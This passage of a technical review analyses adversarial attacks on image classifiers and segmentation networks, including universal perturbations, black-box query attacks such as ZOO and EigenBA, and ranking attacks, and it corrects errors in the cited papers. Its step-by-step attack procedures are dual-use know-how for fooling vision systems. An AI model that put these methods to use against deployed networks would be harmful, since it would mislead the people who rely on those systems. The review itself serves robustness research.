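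The two attacks can be compared more closely by reducing the number of pixels the sparse attack changes until their fooling rates are about the same. The sparse attack then needed 0.27% of the pixels for ResNet-152, 0.37% for ResNet-101, 0.5% for DenseNet-161 and 0.56% for Inception v3. Its l2 length before clipping is at most 1.3 to 1.9 times that of the dense perturbation, depending on the network. By this measure, most of the sparse attack's apparent advantage comes from its larger changes.

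The sparse perturbations transferred well to residual networks. One computed on ViT changed 98% of ResNet-101's predictions, more than the perturbation computed on ResNet-101 itself did, though it changed only 52.5% of ViT's own. The dots in these perturbations don't seem to depend much on the network that produced them, so it would be useful to know how many predictions randomly placed dots of the same strength would change. No perturbation fooled EfficientNet-B3 on more than about 15% of images.

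An obvious defence against isolated dots is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. A 3 × 3 filter reduced the fooling rate on EfficientNet-B0 from 37% to 17%. On DenseNet-161, the rate rose from 89% to 95% after filtering. Larger filters can blur the images enough to cause errors.

### Using the weights instead of images

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, present an attack called IntriUAP, which needs no images to represent the data. Instead of Jacobians at particular inputs, it uses the linear layers of the network, which are the same for every input. Let Wₖ be the matrix of linear layer k and vₖ its top right singular vector. The attack follows a perturbation d through the layers,

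δ₁ = d and δₖ₊₁ = Wₖδₖ,

and maximises Σₖ |δₖ · vₖ| by gradient ascent under an l-infinity limit. The perturbation that reaches each layer should thus have a large component along the direction which that layer amplifies most.

The justification is that if no nonlinear layer can lengthen a perturbation, the network can amplify it by at most the product of the spectral norms of its linear layers. From this bound, Yan and Tian conclude that the linear layers determine how vulnerable the network is. However, the bound can be far above the true amplification, as it was for the small network in the previous section.

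The condition on nonlinear layers also fails for some of the networks in the paper. The max-pooling windows of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet overlap, unlike VGG's, so one changed value can appear in four outputs, which doubles the l2 length of the change.

The formula for δₖ also leaves out the activation pattern, and the small network shows how this can mislead an attacker. The top singular vector of W2, (0.15, −0.03, 0.99), lies almost entirely along the third hidden unit, which is off at (1, 2). Under an l-infinity limit, the sum is largest for d proportional to (1, 1), at 1.93 per unit, compared with 1.84 for (1, −1). But moving along (1, 1) raises both scores equally, so class 1's lead does not change, while moving along (1, −1) reduces it fastest.

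The experiments don't entirely match the formula. Yan and Tian start from an artificial image x, which should cancel out because Wₖ(x + δ) − Wₖx = Wₖδ. But the fooling rate on VGG-16 was 93% with an image based on ImageNet's average colours, 86% with Gaussian noise and 80% with uniform noise. Either the implementation also applies the activation functions, or different starting images led the optimiser to different local maxima.

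Despite these gaps in the theory, IntriUAP was far more effective on the VGG networks than the attack by Khrulkov and Oseledets with the same limit of 10 out of 255. It fooled VGG-16 on 93% of images and VGG-19 on 92%, compared with 52% and 60%. One likely reason is that it uses many layers at once, while the earlier attack uses only one. (One of Yan and Tian's tables lists the older results under the wrong networks.)

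Yan and Tian describe the results as the state of the art among attacks without images. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) compare other attacks of this kind, including their own PSP-UAP, on the same five networks. PSP-UAP uses random crops of the current perturbation plus noise as substitute images and maximises the activations of the network's layers. The IntriUAP row below comes from Yan and Tian, and the other rows come from Lee and colleagues. All figures are fooling rates in per cent, and each attacker had full access to the network.

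| Attack | AlexNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine-UAP | 91.1 | 89.5 | 86.8 | 65.4 | 87.6 | 84.1 |
| AT-UAP-U | 96.7 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 73.2 | 82.6 | 88.0 |
| TRM-UAP | 93.5 | 94.3 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| IntriUAP | 94.0 | 93.4 | 92.3 | 65.5 | 60.4 | 81.1 |
| PSP-UAP | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 85.7 | 81.4 | 90.0 |

AT-UAP-U (Li et al., 2022) has a higher fooling rate than IntriUAP on all five networks. The differences on the VGG networks are around one point and may not be meaningful because the results come from two separate papers, but IntriUAP is clearly weaker on GoogLeNet.

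IntriUAP can also work with only part of the network, because it needs no final scores or loss. When the attacker had half of the linear layers, the fooling rate fell from 94% to 90% on AlexNet and from 60% to 56% on GoogLeNet, but from 92% to 79% on VGG-19 and from 93% to 67% on VGG-16. The paper's abstract reports a drop of only 4%, which matches the AlexNet and GoogLeNet results but not the VGG ones.

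Attackers with many images can still achieve higher fooling rates. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) uses a common setup with 10,000 training images, ten from each ImageNet class, and names SGA as the strongest earlier method. Yan and Tian list fooling rates of 92% to 98% for SGA on the five networks with access to the training data. With only 500 images, SGA's rate on ResNet-152 drops from 94% to 52%, below the 65% that IntriUAP reaches without any images.

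## Attacks that can only query the network

A black-box attacker who receives a network's full numerical output can estimate a JVP from two evaluations by central differences. *Transpose-free linear algebra* (Halikias, Hochstenbach and Townsend, 2026) points out that no similar expression exists for products with the transpose, Jᵀ. PGD and the power method for singular vectors both need these products, so the attacker can't run either in the usual way.

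### What products with J alone reveal

*Operator learning without the adjoint* (Boullé, Halikias and colleagues, 2024) uses a rank-one matrix, J = abᵀ, where a and b are vectors of n numbers, to show what is lost without access to Jᵀ. The direction J stretches most is b. Every product Jx equals (b · x)a, so the first query reveals the direction of a, but each query gives only one number about b. A single product with Jᵀ would return a multiple of b. Without it, recovering J takes n products.

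Prior knowledge of J can reduce the number of products needed to recover it. If every diagonal of J is constant, as in a one-dimensional convolution, the first and last columns contain all the entries, so two forward products recover the whole matrix.

For a general matrix, Halikias and colleagues prove that fewer than n forward products can't determine the spectral norm. After fewer than n queries, at least one direction is perpendicular to all those the attacker has tried, and the matrix could map it to any vector without changing the results so far. In the small network, the query (1, 0) returns the first column, (3, 4). The second column could be (1, 0), which gives a spectral norm of 5.04, or (0, 100), which gives a norm just over 100.

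An estimate that has stopped rising also doesn't guarantee that it is close to the true norm. Arnoldi iteration, a standard method, estimates the norm by repeatedly multiplying a starting vector by the matrix. Halikias and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of positive numbers that never decreases, some matrix produces exactly that sequence of estimates, so the estimates could stay flat for thousands of rounds and then jump.

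These are worst cases, and a trained network's Jacobian may be easier. Bresch, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Matrix-free stochastic calculation of operator norms without using adjoints*, find the norm by random search. At each step, their method draws a random direction and finds the combination of it and the current direction that the matrix stretches most. This takes little arithmetic once the matrix's products with both directions are known. The method converges to the true maximum with probability 1, but convergence is sublinear, so each step removes a smaller and smaller share of the remaining error. In the small network, one step is enough because two directions span the input space. For an image with 184,320 pixels, the search could take a very long time.

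### Eigenvectors instead of singular vectors

If J is square, the attacker can use each output change as the next input direction. In the small network, (1, 0) gives (3, 4), which has the direction (0.6, 0.8). That direction gives (2.6, 2.4), and further rounds approach the direction of (1, 1). J maps (1, 1) to (4, 4), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector, a vector that J only multiplies by a number, and 4 is its eigenvalue. The other eigenvalue is −1, so each round shrinks the component along the other eigenvector to a quarter of its size relative to the component along (1, 1).

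J stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 4, compared with 5.04 for the top singular vector. An eigenvalue is never larger in magnitude than the top singular value, but it can be far smaller. For example, the matrix

```
[ 0  100 ]
[ 0    0 ]
```

stretches the second input by a factor of 100, although its only eigenvalue is 0. The two kinds of vector coincide, up to sign, if J is symmetric. In that case J and Jᵀ are the same matrix, and a forward product is also a VJP.

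Eigenvectors are little use against classifiers. Most classifiers have far fewer outputs than inputs, so J isn't square and has no eigenvectors. The small network has a square Jacobian, but its top eigenvector raises both scores equally, so the predicted class doesn't change. In a network that turns one image into another, each output pixel has a matching input pixel, and an eigenvector is a pattern that, when added to the input, reappears in the output at a different strength. Shibata and colleagues call such a pattern a penetrative perturbation.

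### An attack on a segmentation network

Shibata and colleagues search for the top eigenvector with ARPACK, a library of eigenvalue solvers, which they call through SciPy, a scientific computing library for Python. The attack has four steps:

1. The solver supplies a direction v of length 1.
2. The attacker estimates Jv by central differences, with a step of 0.0001.
3. The solver uses Jv to choose the next direction, and steps 1 and 2 repeat until the estimate of the top eigenvalue settles.
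4. The attacker multiplies the final unit vector by 0.002n and adds it to all three colour channels of the image.

The paper gives the error of the estimate in step 2 as proportional to the cube of the step size. The error should be proportional to the square, because dividing by the step size removes one power.

The target was a U-Net trained on 367 street photographs to mark cars, with the image classifier EfficientNet-B3 as its encoder. The researchers attacked 233 test images, each with n = 184,320 pixels. The solver needed 39 evaluations per image on average, while estimating the full Jacobian by central differences would require 368,640. The attack also never stored the Jacobian, which would take up 136 GB.

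They measured the damage with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true car regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. A perfect prediction scores 1. The mean score was 0.25 under attack and 0.83 with uniform random noise of the same magnitude. With four other versions of EfficientNet, the mean score ranged from 0.25 to 0.44 under attack and from 0.75 to 0.83 with noise.

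The perturbation does more damage than this noise, but part of the difference may come from location, because the eigenvectors are concentrated around the cars while the noise covers the whole image. A closer comparison would keep the size of the change at every pixel and randomise its sign. The paper gives no Dice score for the unperturbed images, so the damage from noise alone is unknown.

### The symmetric solver

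The attack uses `eigsh`, which is for real symmetric matrices, according to SciPy. Shibata and colleagues acknowledge that a network's Jacobian is generally not symmetric and that this may affect convergence. They argue that only the symmetric solver will run, because a nonsymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvectors and a network accepts only real inputs.

This argument is mistaken. SciPy's separate function for nonsymmetric matrices also needs only forward products. According to a comment in SciPy's source code, ARPACK returns the real and imaginary parts of a complex eigenvector in real-valued arrays. The solver multiplies J only by real vectors, so the attacker never has to submit a complex image. If the top eigenvector is complex, the attacker can try its real and imaginary parts as directions.

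A symmetric solver can return something that isn't an eigenvector, because it computes only one of each pair of mirrored entries and uses it in both places. In the small network, these two entries are 1 and 4, and the true top eigenvalue is 4. Starting from (1, 0), the solver would use 4 for both entries and return a top eigenvalue of 5.77, while starting from (0, 1), it would use 1 for both and return 3.30.

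The resulting directions may still be good for an attack. J stretches the two directions in this example by factors of 4.47 and 4.96, both more than it stretches the true eigenvector. The high damage in the experiment is therefore no evidence that the solver found eigenvectors. Comparing Jv for the final v with the reported eigenvalue times v would have settled the question with two more evaluations per image, but the paper doesn't report such a check.

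### The size of the perturbation

With n = 184,320, the factor 0.002n makes the l2 norm of the perturbation about 369 in each colour channel. Spread evenly over the image, this is a change of 0.86 per pixel. The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. The change would be invisible on a scale of 0 to 255, but almost as large as the change from black to white on a scale of 0 to 1.

The results give conflicting evidence about the scale of the noise. Shibata and colleagues compared the original and perturbed images with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The random noise reduced it to 0.106. Noise of 0.86 on a scale of 0 to 255 would barely lower the index, so this suggests a much shorter scale. Yet the network had a Dice score of 0.83 on the noisy images, which would be surprisingly good if the noise were that heavy.

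The attacked images had a mean SSIM of 0.86, presumably because most of each image hardly changed. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, however, a perturbation of length 369 concentrated around the cars would push many pixels outside that range, and the paper describes no step that clips them. Without knowing the pixel scale, we can't conclude from the experiment that a small perturbation can defeat the network.

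The finite-difference step is also too small for 8-bit images. With a step size of 0.0001, a direction of length 1 spread over all the pixels changes each pixel by about 0.0000002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The smallest change an 8-bit image can store is about 17,000 times as large. A service that accepts ordinary image files would round the change away, so the attack in this form needs a service that accepts unrounded pixel values.

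### Failure of the linear prediction

In the linear approximation, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue should change the output most. Shibata and colleagues tested eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues, all scaled to the same length. The table shows the solver's eigenvalues for one example image and the mean scores over the test images.

| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue, one image | Dice | SSIM |
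|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −14.5 | 0.251 | 0.860 |
| 2nd | −11.7 | 0.201 | 0.838 |
| 3rd | −10.2 | 0.145 | 0.822 |
| 4th | 9.53 | 0.129 | 0.799 |
| 10th | −6.87 | 0.109 | 0.707 |
| 20th | −5.62 | 0.095 | 0.590 |

Eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues do more damage. The 20th eigenvector should change the output only 39% as much as the first, but it reduced the Dice score to 0.095.

The perturbation is far too long for the linear approximation to hold. For the example image, the approximation predicts an output change of length 14.5 × 369, or about 5,300. The network's final sigmoid function keeps every output between 0 and 1, so the change in its 184,320 outputs can have a length of at most 429. Shibata and colleagues also give the sigmoid and the size of the step as reasons the pattern doesn't reappear in the output as predicted.

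This limit may explain the order in the table. Once a pixel's label has flipped, perturbing that pixel more strongly does no further damage, so a perturbation that covers more pixels can do better than a concentrated one. The falling SSIM fits this explanation, since it indicates that the later eigenvectors alter more of the image. Coverage alone isn't enough, because random noise covers the whole image and does much less damage.

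### The number of queries

Shibata and colleagues describe the number of queries as O(1), meaning that it doesn't grow with the image. The experiment used only one image size, so it can't confirm this. The average of 39 queries probably reflects a SciPy default. When asked for one eigenvector, SciPy builds 20 vectors before its first estimate, which takes about 20 products, or 40 evaluations. It then starts further rounds if the estimate hasn't converged. The number of evaluations in the first round doesn't depend on n, but the number of rounds depends on the eigenvalues of J and has no fixed limit.

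An attacker may not need to run the solver to full convergence. Loosening its tolerance from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻³ changed the mean Dice score only from 0.251 to 0.254.

The paper compares its query count and memory with those of ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), a black-box attack. It lists ZOO as needing O(hw) evaluations and O(h²w²) memory, on the grounds that ZOO computes the columns of the Jacobian. The memory figure is wrong, because *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) first reduces the network's outputs to a single loss. The Jacobian of that loss is one row of n numbers, so each column is a single number. The same holds for a segmentation network if the attacker scores the whole output with one loss.

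ZOO estimates each entry of the loss gradient from two evaluations of the network. For Inception-v3, a classifier with 268,203 input values, a full gradient would take 536,406 evaluations. The attack instead updates 128 randomly chosen values per step, which takes 256 evaluations. Its optimiser stores three numbers per input value, or 3.2 MB at 32-bit precision. A matrix with one entry for each pair of input values would take 288 GB.

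Chen and colleagues also reduced the number of values to search. In their untargeted attack on Inception-v3, they optimised a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, and enlarged it to full size. With a limit of 1,500 steps, or 384,000 evaluations, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images and took about 20 minutes per image. A white-box attack succeeded on all 150 with a third of the l2 distortion.

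A targeted attack took longer. The researchers picked an image of a bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, and made the network label it a grand piano. They gradually enlarged the search space to 128 × 128 and concentrated on the regions that had changed most. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 steps, or about 3.9 million evaluations. It failed without the gradual enlargement.

The two attacks differ greatly in the number of evaluations, 39 against 384,000, but they also solve different problems. ZOO optimizes a loss that the attacker chooses, so it can target a particular class, while the eigenvector depends only on J. The perturbations may also differ greatly in size. ZOO's average change on ImageNet was about 0.2% of the intensity range per value. Shibata and colleagues' change would be similar, at 0.3%, if their pixels run from 0 to 255, but about 370 times as large as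 ZOO's if they run from 0 to 1.

### Singular vectors from a substitute network

Attackers who have a different network with known weights can compute singular vectors from that one and spend their queries on the target. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, present such an attack, called EigenBA. The substitute is a pretrained classifier, and the attack uses only its encoder h, which turns an image into a list of 512 numbers (the representation). The attack treats the target as if it were this encoder followed by an unknown function. By the chain rule, the gradient of the target's probability for the correct class is then

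∇p = Jₕᵀg,

where Jₕ is the encoder's Jacobian and g is the gradient of the unknown function. The attacker can compute Jₕ without any queries, so the queries are needed only for the 512 numbers in g.

EigenBA proceeds as follows:

1. Compute Jₕ at the current image and find its top right singular vectors.
2. For each singular vector q, query the target with the image moved a fixed distance along −q. Keep the change if it lowers the probability of the correct class.
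3. If it doesn't, query with the image moved along +q and keep that change if it helps.
4. Stop when the predicted class changes. If it hasn't changed after all the singular vectors, return to step 1.

The queries thus also determine the sign, which a singular vector does not specify. Zhou and colleagues prove that these directions are the best choice on average if every direction of g is equally likely.

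EigenBA forms Jₕ explicitly, which is practical because the representation has only 512 numbers, whatever the size of the image. According to *Appendix for Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, the ImageNet experiments average neighbouring pixels in each row, which reduces the matrix from 512 × 150,528 to 512 × 37,632. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the smaller matrix takes 77 MB instead of 308 MB. Computing the singular vectors takes about 2 seconds, and the attack uses the top 100.

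A matrix-free method would save little computation here. Computing all the rows of Jₕ takes 512 VJPs, while finding 100 singular vectors without forming Jₕ takes at least 100 JVPs and 100 VJPs, and usually several times as many.

Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images per target. SimBA, one of the comparison methods, tries changing one input value at a time, in random order, and SimBA-DCT tries smooth wave patterns instead. Trans-FGM uses the same substitute as EigenBA, but moves along randomly chosen rows of Jₕ instead of singular vectors. The table gives the average number of queries for untargeted attacks, including failed ones.

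| Target and its training data | Substitute's training data | SimBA | SimBA-DCT | Trans-FGM | EigenBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | ImageNet | 1,417 | 933 | 843 | 518 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | ImageNet | 3,533 | 2,169 | 1,733 | 1,356 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 467 | 436 | 135 | 99 |
| ResNet-50, WebVision | ImageNet | 1,672 | 1,068 | 1,375 | 861 |

EigenBA needed the fewest queries in all four tests and succeeded on 96% to nearly 100% of images. Its advantage over Trans-FGM suggests that the singular vectors help beyond merely having access to a substitute. In the last two tests, the substitute and the target had different classes, so the substitute's class predictions would have helped little.

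EigenBA's advantage over SimBA-DCT on ResNet-50 with ImageNet is less clear than it appears from the query counts, because its perturbations were 17% longer on average. In a targeted attack on the same network, both attacks succeeded about 81% of the time, and EigenBA averaged 4,140 queries to SimBA-DCT's 5,437, but EigenBA's perturbations were 20% longer. Zhou and colleagues also left out three attacks that use the substitute's class probabilities, although they acknowledge that these attacks are more efficient when both networks have the same classes.

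EigenBA uses more computation to reduce the number of queries. Attacking the 1,000 WebVision images took 19 hours, compared with 6 for SimBA and 10 for SimBA-DCT. EigenBA still works with 8-bit images, although rounding the pixels raised the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 518 to 617.

EigenBA also needs a reasonably good substitute. To test this, Zhou and colleagues used a copy of the target as the substitute and set a random share of its weights to zero. With the intact copy, EigenBA needed an average of 88 queries on CIFAR-10. With 30% of the weights removed, the average rose to 195, still well below SimBA-DCT's 440 in this test. With 40% removed, EigenBA needed 382 queries, but its perturbations were a third longer than SimBA-DCT's. With half removed, it needed 700 queries and was worse than SimBA-DCT on both query count and perturbation length.

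## Attacks that need more than a single product

A white-box attacker can multiply by both J and Jᵀ, but some attacks must also solve equations or inequalities whose coefficients come from J or from a matrix of second derivatives. Iterative solvers can do this using only matrix-vector products, though they need many per attack step, and the usual way to speed them up requires the norms of individual rows.

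### The nearest adversarial point in a linear region

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class is a quadratic program, which means minimising a quadratic function (here the squared distance) under linear inequalities. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, solve such programs in one region after another. For an image x, they look for the point z that minimises

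½‖z − x‖² subject to Az ≤ b and 0 ≤ z ≤ 1.

One row of A, together with the matching entry of b, requires another class to score at least as high as the correct one. The other rows keep each hidden unit on its current side of zero, so z stays inside the region. In the small network, if we ignore the limits on pixel values, the class condition near (1, 2) is z₂ − z₁ ≤ 0, which gives the row (−1, 1). The nearest point that satisfies it is (1.5, 1.5), which is 0.71 away.

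Apart from signs, A is a stack of the Jacobians of the hidden layers, with about one row per unit. The largest network in the experiments has 2.9 million units and its inputs are CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 numbers each, so A would take up 35 GB.

The solver avoids A by working on the dual problem, which has one unknown for each inequality. Give each inequality a multiplier μᵢ ≥ 0 and leave the limits on pixel values aside for the moment. The Lagrangian is

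½‖z − x‖² + μ · (Az − b).

Its derivative with respect to z is zero at z = x − Aᵀμ. Substituting this z gives the dual problem, which is to maximise

q(μ) = −½‖Aᵀμ‖² + μ · (Ax − b).

The gradient of q is Ax − b − AAᵀμ. This equals Az − b, the amount by which z violates each inequality. Gradient ascent therefore repeats three steps:

1. Compute z = x − Aᵀμ and clip its entries to between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the violations Az − b.
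3. Add a small multiple of the violations to μ and set any negative entries to zero.

Each round takes one product with Aᵀ and one with A. One forward-mode pass can compute the product with A for all layers, since it computes the change in every hidden unit on its way to the output. One backward sweep can compute the product with Aᵀ by adding each layer's multipliers when it reaches that layer.

In the small network, only the class condition matters. With μ = 0, z is (1, 2) and the violation is 1. A step size of 0.5 gives μ = 0.5, and z becomes (1, 2) − 0.5 · (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), which is the answer.

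The dual also lets the attacker abandon some regions early. Since q never exceeds the minimum of ½‖z − x‖² over a region, once q reaches half the squared distance from x to the closest adversarial image found so far, the region cannot contain a closer one.

### The cost of rescaling the rows

The step size for μ depends on the top singular value of A, which Croce and colleagues estimate with 20 rounds of the power method. Rows of very different lengths slow the solver. Suppose A has two perpendicular rows, one 100 times as long as the other. A step size that suits the long row is 10,000 times too small for the short one, so plain gradient ascent takes about 46,000 steps to remove 99% of the short row's violation. Dividing each row and its entry of b by the row's length fixes this without changing which points satisfy the inequalities.

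However, the solver doesn't have the row lengths. One VJP returns one row, so the largest network would need 2.9 million of them. Forward mode needs only 3,072 JVPs to return all the columns, and a program can add their squared entries to a running total for each row. That is still about three times as many products as the solver itself uses in its 500 rounds of two. A also changes with every region, so the attacker would have to repeat the calculation each time.

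Croce and colleagues instead compute the lengths of 10 rows per layer and divide all of that layer's rows by the average length. This works reasonably well because lengths vary more between layers than within them. They make the row for the class condition longer so the solver satisfies it sooner.

### Results of the region search

The search starts on the line between the image and a training image of another class, at the point where the predicted class changes. It then samples points near the best adversarial image so far and solves the quadratic program in each new region. A run covers 400 or 500 regions from each of several starting points.

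The attack was most useful against an MNIST classifier adversarially trained with an l-infinity limit. The table shows how many of 500 test images the network still classified correctly under attacks with an l2 limit instead.

| l2 limit | PGD, 10,000 random starts | Carlini and Wagner | Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
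| 2.5 | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

Testing this network with only the standard attacks would have made it look much more robust than it is. The region search had a much smaller advantage elsewhere. On the main CIFAR-10 networks, Carlini and Wagner's attack was slightly stronger on average, and on the network with 2.9 million units, the region search did about as well as PGD with 1,000 starts.

The search is also slow. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 150 hours for 500 images, compared with 55 hours for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 18 hours per perturbation limit for PGD with 10,000 starts. The region search works only for piecewise linear networks, so the researchers had to replace a normalisation step in the largest network they tested.

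### Ranking several classes at once

An ordered top-K attack makes a classifier rank K chosen classes first, in a chosen order. For example, the attacker might want a photograph of a cat to produce car, tree and table as the top three predictions, in that order. With 1,000 classes, 999 inequalities between logits must hold. K − 1 of them compare neighbouring targets, and the rest compare the last target with each non-target class.

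*QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) solves a quadratic program over the features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer. Because that layer is linear, the inequalities that define the desired ranking are linear in the features, and their coefficients are weights that the network already stores. Each step finds the nearest feature vector with that ranking, then uses backpropagation to move the image's features towards it. The only Jacobian product is therefore an ordinary VJP. However, a small change in the features may require a large change in the image.

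Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, avoid this problem with an attack called RisingAttacK. It linearises the whole network and searches for the smallest image change δ that satisfies Aδ ≤ c, where each row of A is now the difference between two rows of J. After each step, it linearises again at the new image.

RisingAttacK forms its Jacobian explicitly, using PyTorch's `jacrev` in chunks of 100 rows. This is practical because it keeps only 6K + 1 rows: one for each target, 5K for the strongest other classes, and one for a smooth maximum of all the rest. For K = 30 and images of 150,528 numbers, the 181 rows take up 109 MB. (The paper gives 101 rows for K = 20, but the formula gives 121. The timings fit 121, as the time per image rose by about a third between K = 15, with 91 rows, and K = 20.)

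The attack then computes the singular vectors of A and writes δ as a combination of the right singular vectors. The shortest solution must have this form, because any component perpendicular to every row of A would lengthen δ without changing Aδ. For the same reason, δ equals Aᵀw for some weights w, so an attacker who knew w could compute δ with a single VJP. Having the explicit matrix makes it convenient to find w. A matrix-free solver could also find w, but it might need hundreds of products, whereas 181 VJPs supply the whole matrix.

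The paper's derivation contains an error. With A = UΣVᵀ, it multiplies both sides of the inequalities by Uᵀ, whose entries have mixed signs. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so the new inequalities aren't equivalent to the old ones. Substituting the singular vectors directly into Aδ ≤ c would avoid the error without adding unknowns. The reported success rates don't depend on this step, because they count only images that actually produced the chosen ranking.

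### RisingAttacK against QuadAttacK

The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images and five random lists of targets for each K. The table gives success rates (%) after 60 steps, with QuadAttacK before the slash and RisingAttacK after it. ViT-B and DeiT-B are vision transformers.

| K | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 98 |
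| 5 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 57 | 100 / 100 |
| 10 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 91 / 99 | 98 / 100 |
| 15 | 94 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 100 |
| 20 | 83 / 83 | 83 / 98 | 78 / 99 | 96 / 100 |
| 25 | 60 / 84 | 17 / 94 | 69 / 99 | 86 / 99 |
| 30 | 21 / 66 | 0 / 41 | 33 / 95 | 6 / 52 |

RisingAttacK has a clear advantage for long lists. Its perturbations were also smaller in most cases. On ResNet-50 with K = 20, their average l2 length was 3.7, compared with 10.1 for QuadAttacK. (The paper's tables appear to swap the l1 and l2 labels, since an l2 norm can't exceed the l1 norm of the same vector.)

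The paper's claim that RisingAttacK is consistently better relies on a combined score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of perturbation sizes. On ViT-B with K = 5, the score is 1.76 to 1 in RisingAttacK's favour, even though RisingAttacK succeeded on 57% of attempts and QuadAttacK on nearly 100%.

For the same number of steps, RisingAttacK also does more computation than QuadAttacK, because each of its steps computes many rows of J. At K = 30, it took 4 to 10 times as long. On ResNet-50 with K = 20, 30 steps of RisingAttacK took 3.7 seconds per image and succeeded 7% of the time, while 60 steps of QuadAttacK took 3.4 seconds and succeeded 83% of the time, though its perturbations were about three times as large. Neither attack ran for more than 60 steps, so it's unclear how much QuadAttacK would gain from extra time.

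### Row lengths from random signs

When J has too many rows to compute one by one, random vectors can estimate all their lengths together. Let G = JJᵀ. Its diagonal entry Gᵢᵢ is the squared length of row i. Choose a vector s whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, compute Gs with one VJP and one JVP, and multiply entry i of the result by sᵢ:

sᵢ(Gs)ᵢ = Gᵢᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where the sum runs over all j other than i.

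The first term is exact because sᵢ² = 1. Each product sᵢsⱼ in the sum is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero. In the small network,

```
G = [ 10  12 ]
    [ 12  16 ]
```

The signs (1, 1) give the estimate (22, 28), and the signs (1, −1) give (−2, 4). The mean of the two estimates is (10, 16), the exact diagonal.

A single estimate can be poor, as the negative value for a squared length shows. Its variance for row i is the sum of Gᵢⱼ² over all j ≠ i, so the estimate is noisier when row i has large inner products with many other rows.

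The random JVPs used to measure a network's overall sensitivity can also be used to estimate row lengths, because the square of entry i of Jv averages to the squared length of row i. In the small network, the squares are (16, 16) for v = (1, 1) and (4, 16) for v = (1, −1), which again average to (10, 16). With a few such products, Croce and colleagues might have obtained a rough length for every row of A instead of one average per layer.

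*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) applies the estimator to JJᵀ to find the longest row of J. The length of that row is the two-to-infinity norm of J, listed in the earlier table as the (2, ∞)-operator norm. The paper's algorithm, TwINEst, averages several estimates of the diagonal, picks the row with the largest value and computes that row exactly with one more VJP, so the estimates only have to identify the right row. In the small network, the second entry is larger in both estimates, (22, 28) and (−2, 4), so either one is enough to identify the second row. The extra VJP then returns (4, 0), which has an exact length of 4.

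The generalised power method can also search for the longest row, but it may converge to the wrong one. Tsyganov and colleagues demonstrate this with the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1. If the starting vector's second entry is more than twice its first, the method selects the second row and stays there, returning 1 instead of 2. This happens for 29.5% of random starts.

TwINEst may need many samples when the longest rows have similar lengths. The paper's bound on the number of samples grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two largest squared lengths. A second version, TwINEst++, reduces the growth to 1/Δ. It uses some of the products to find the directions in which G is largest, computes their contribution to the diagonal exactly, and applies random signs only to the remainder.

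In tests on random 5,000 × 5,000 matrices with Δ = 0.1, TwINEst was consistently accurate after about 400 iterations, while the power method did not converge to the right answer. TwINEst++ converged fastest on the Jacobian of a CIFAR-100 classifier, but that Jacobian has only 100 rows, so 100 VJPs would give the entire matrix. The method would save more computation on a network with image-sized output, which the paper doesn't test.

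### Column lengths and regularisation

Swapping J and Jᵀ gives the lengths of the columns instead, which an attacker needs when only one input value may change. As a defence, Tsyganov and colleagues add a training penalty on the squared length of the longest column, which discourages the network from relying heavily on any single input value. (They write J with one row per input, so their longest row is the longest column here.) They estimate the squared length from five products, four of which run in parallel.

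On CIFAR-100, the penalty raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 11.7% to 14.5%, while a spectral-norm penalty left it at 11.3%. On TinyImageNet, it raised accuracy from 20.2% to 23.4%. These gains are modest. They may not hold up against stronger attacks, because the PGD attack took only two steps with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Updating the penalty only once every 50 training steps added almost no training time and still improved accuracy on unperturbed images by up to one percentage point.

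### Second derivatives

A gradient step treats the loss as linear. A second-order attack also includes its curvature:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½δᵀHδ,

where g is the input gradient and H is the Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives. For an ImageNet classifier, H would take up 91 GB. But H is also the Jacobian of the gradient, so two gradients give an approximate product:

Hv ≈ (∇L(x + ηv) − ∇L(x)) / η.

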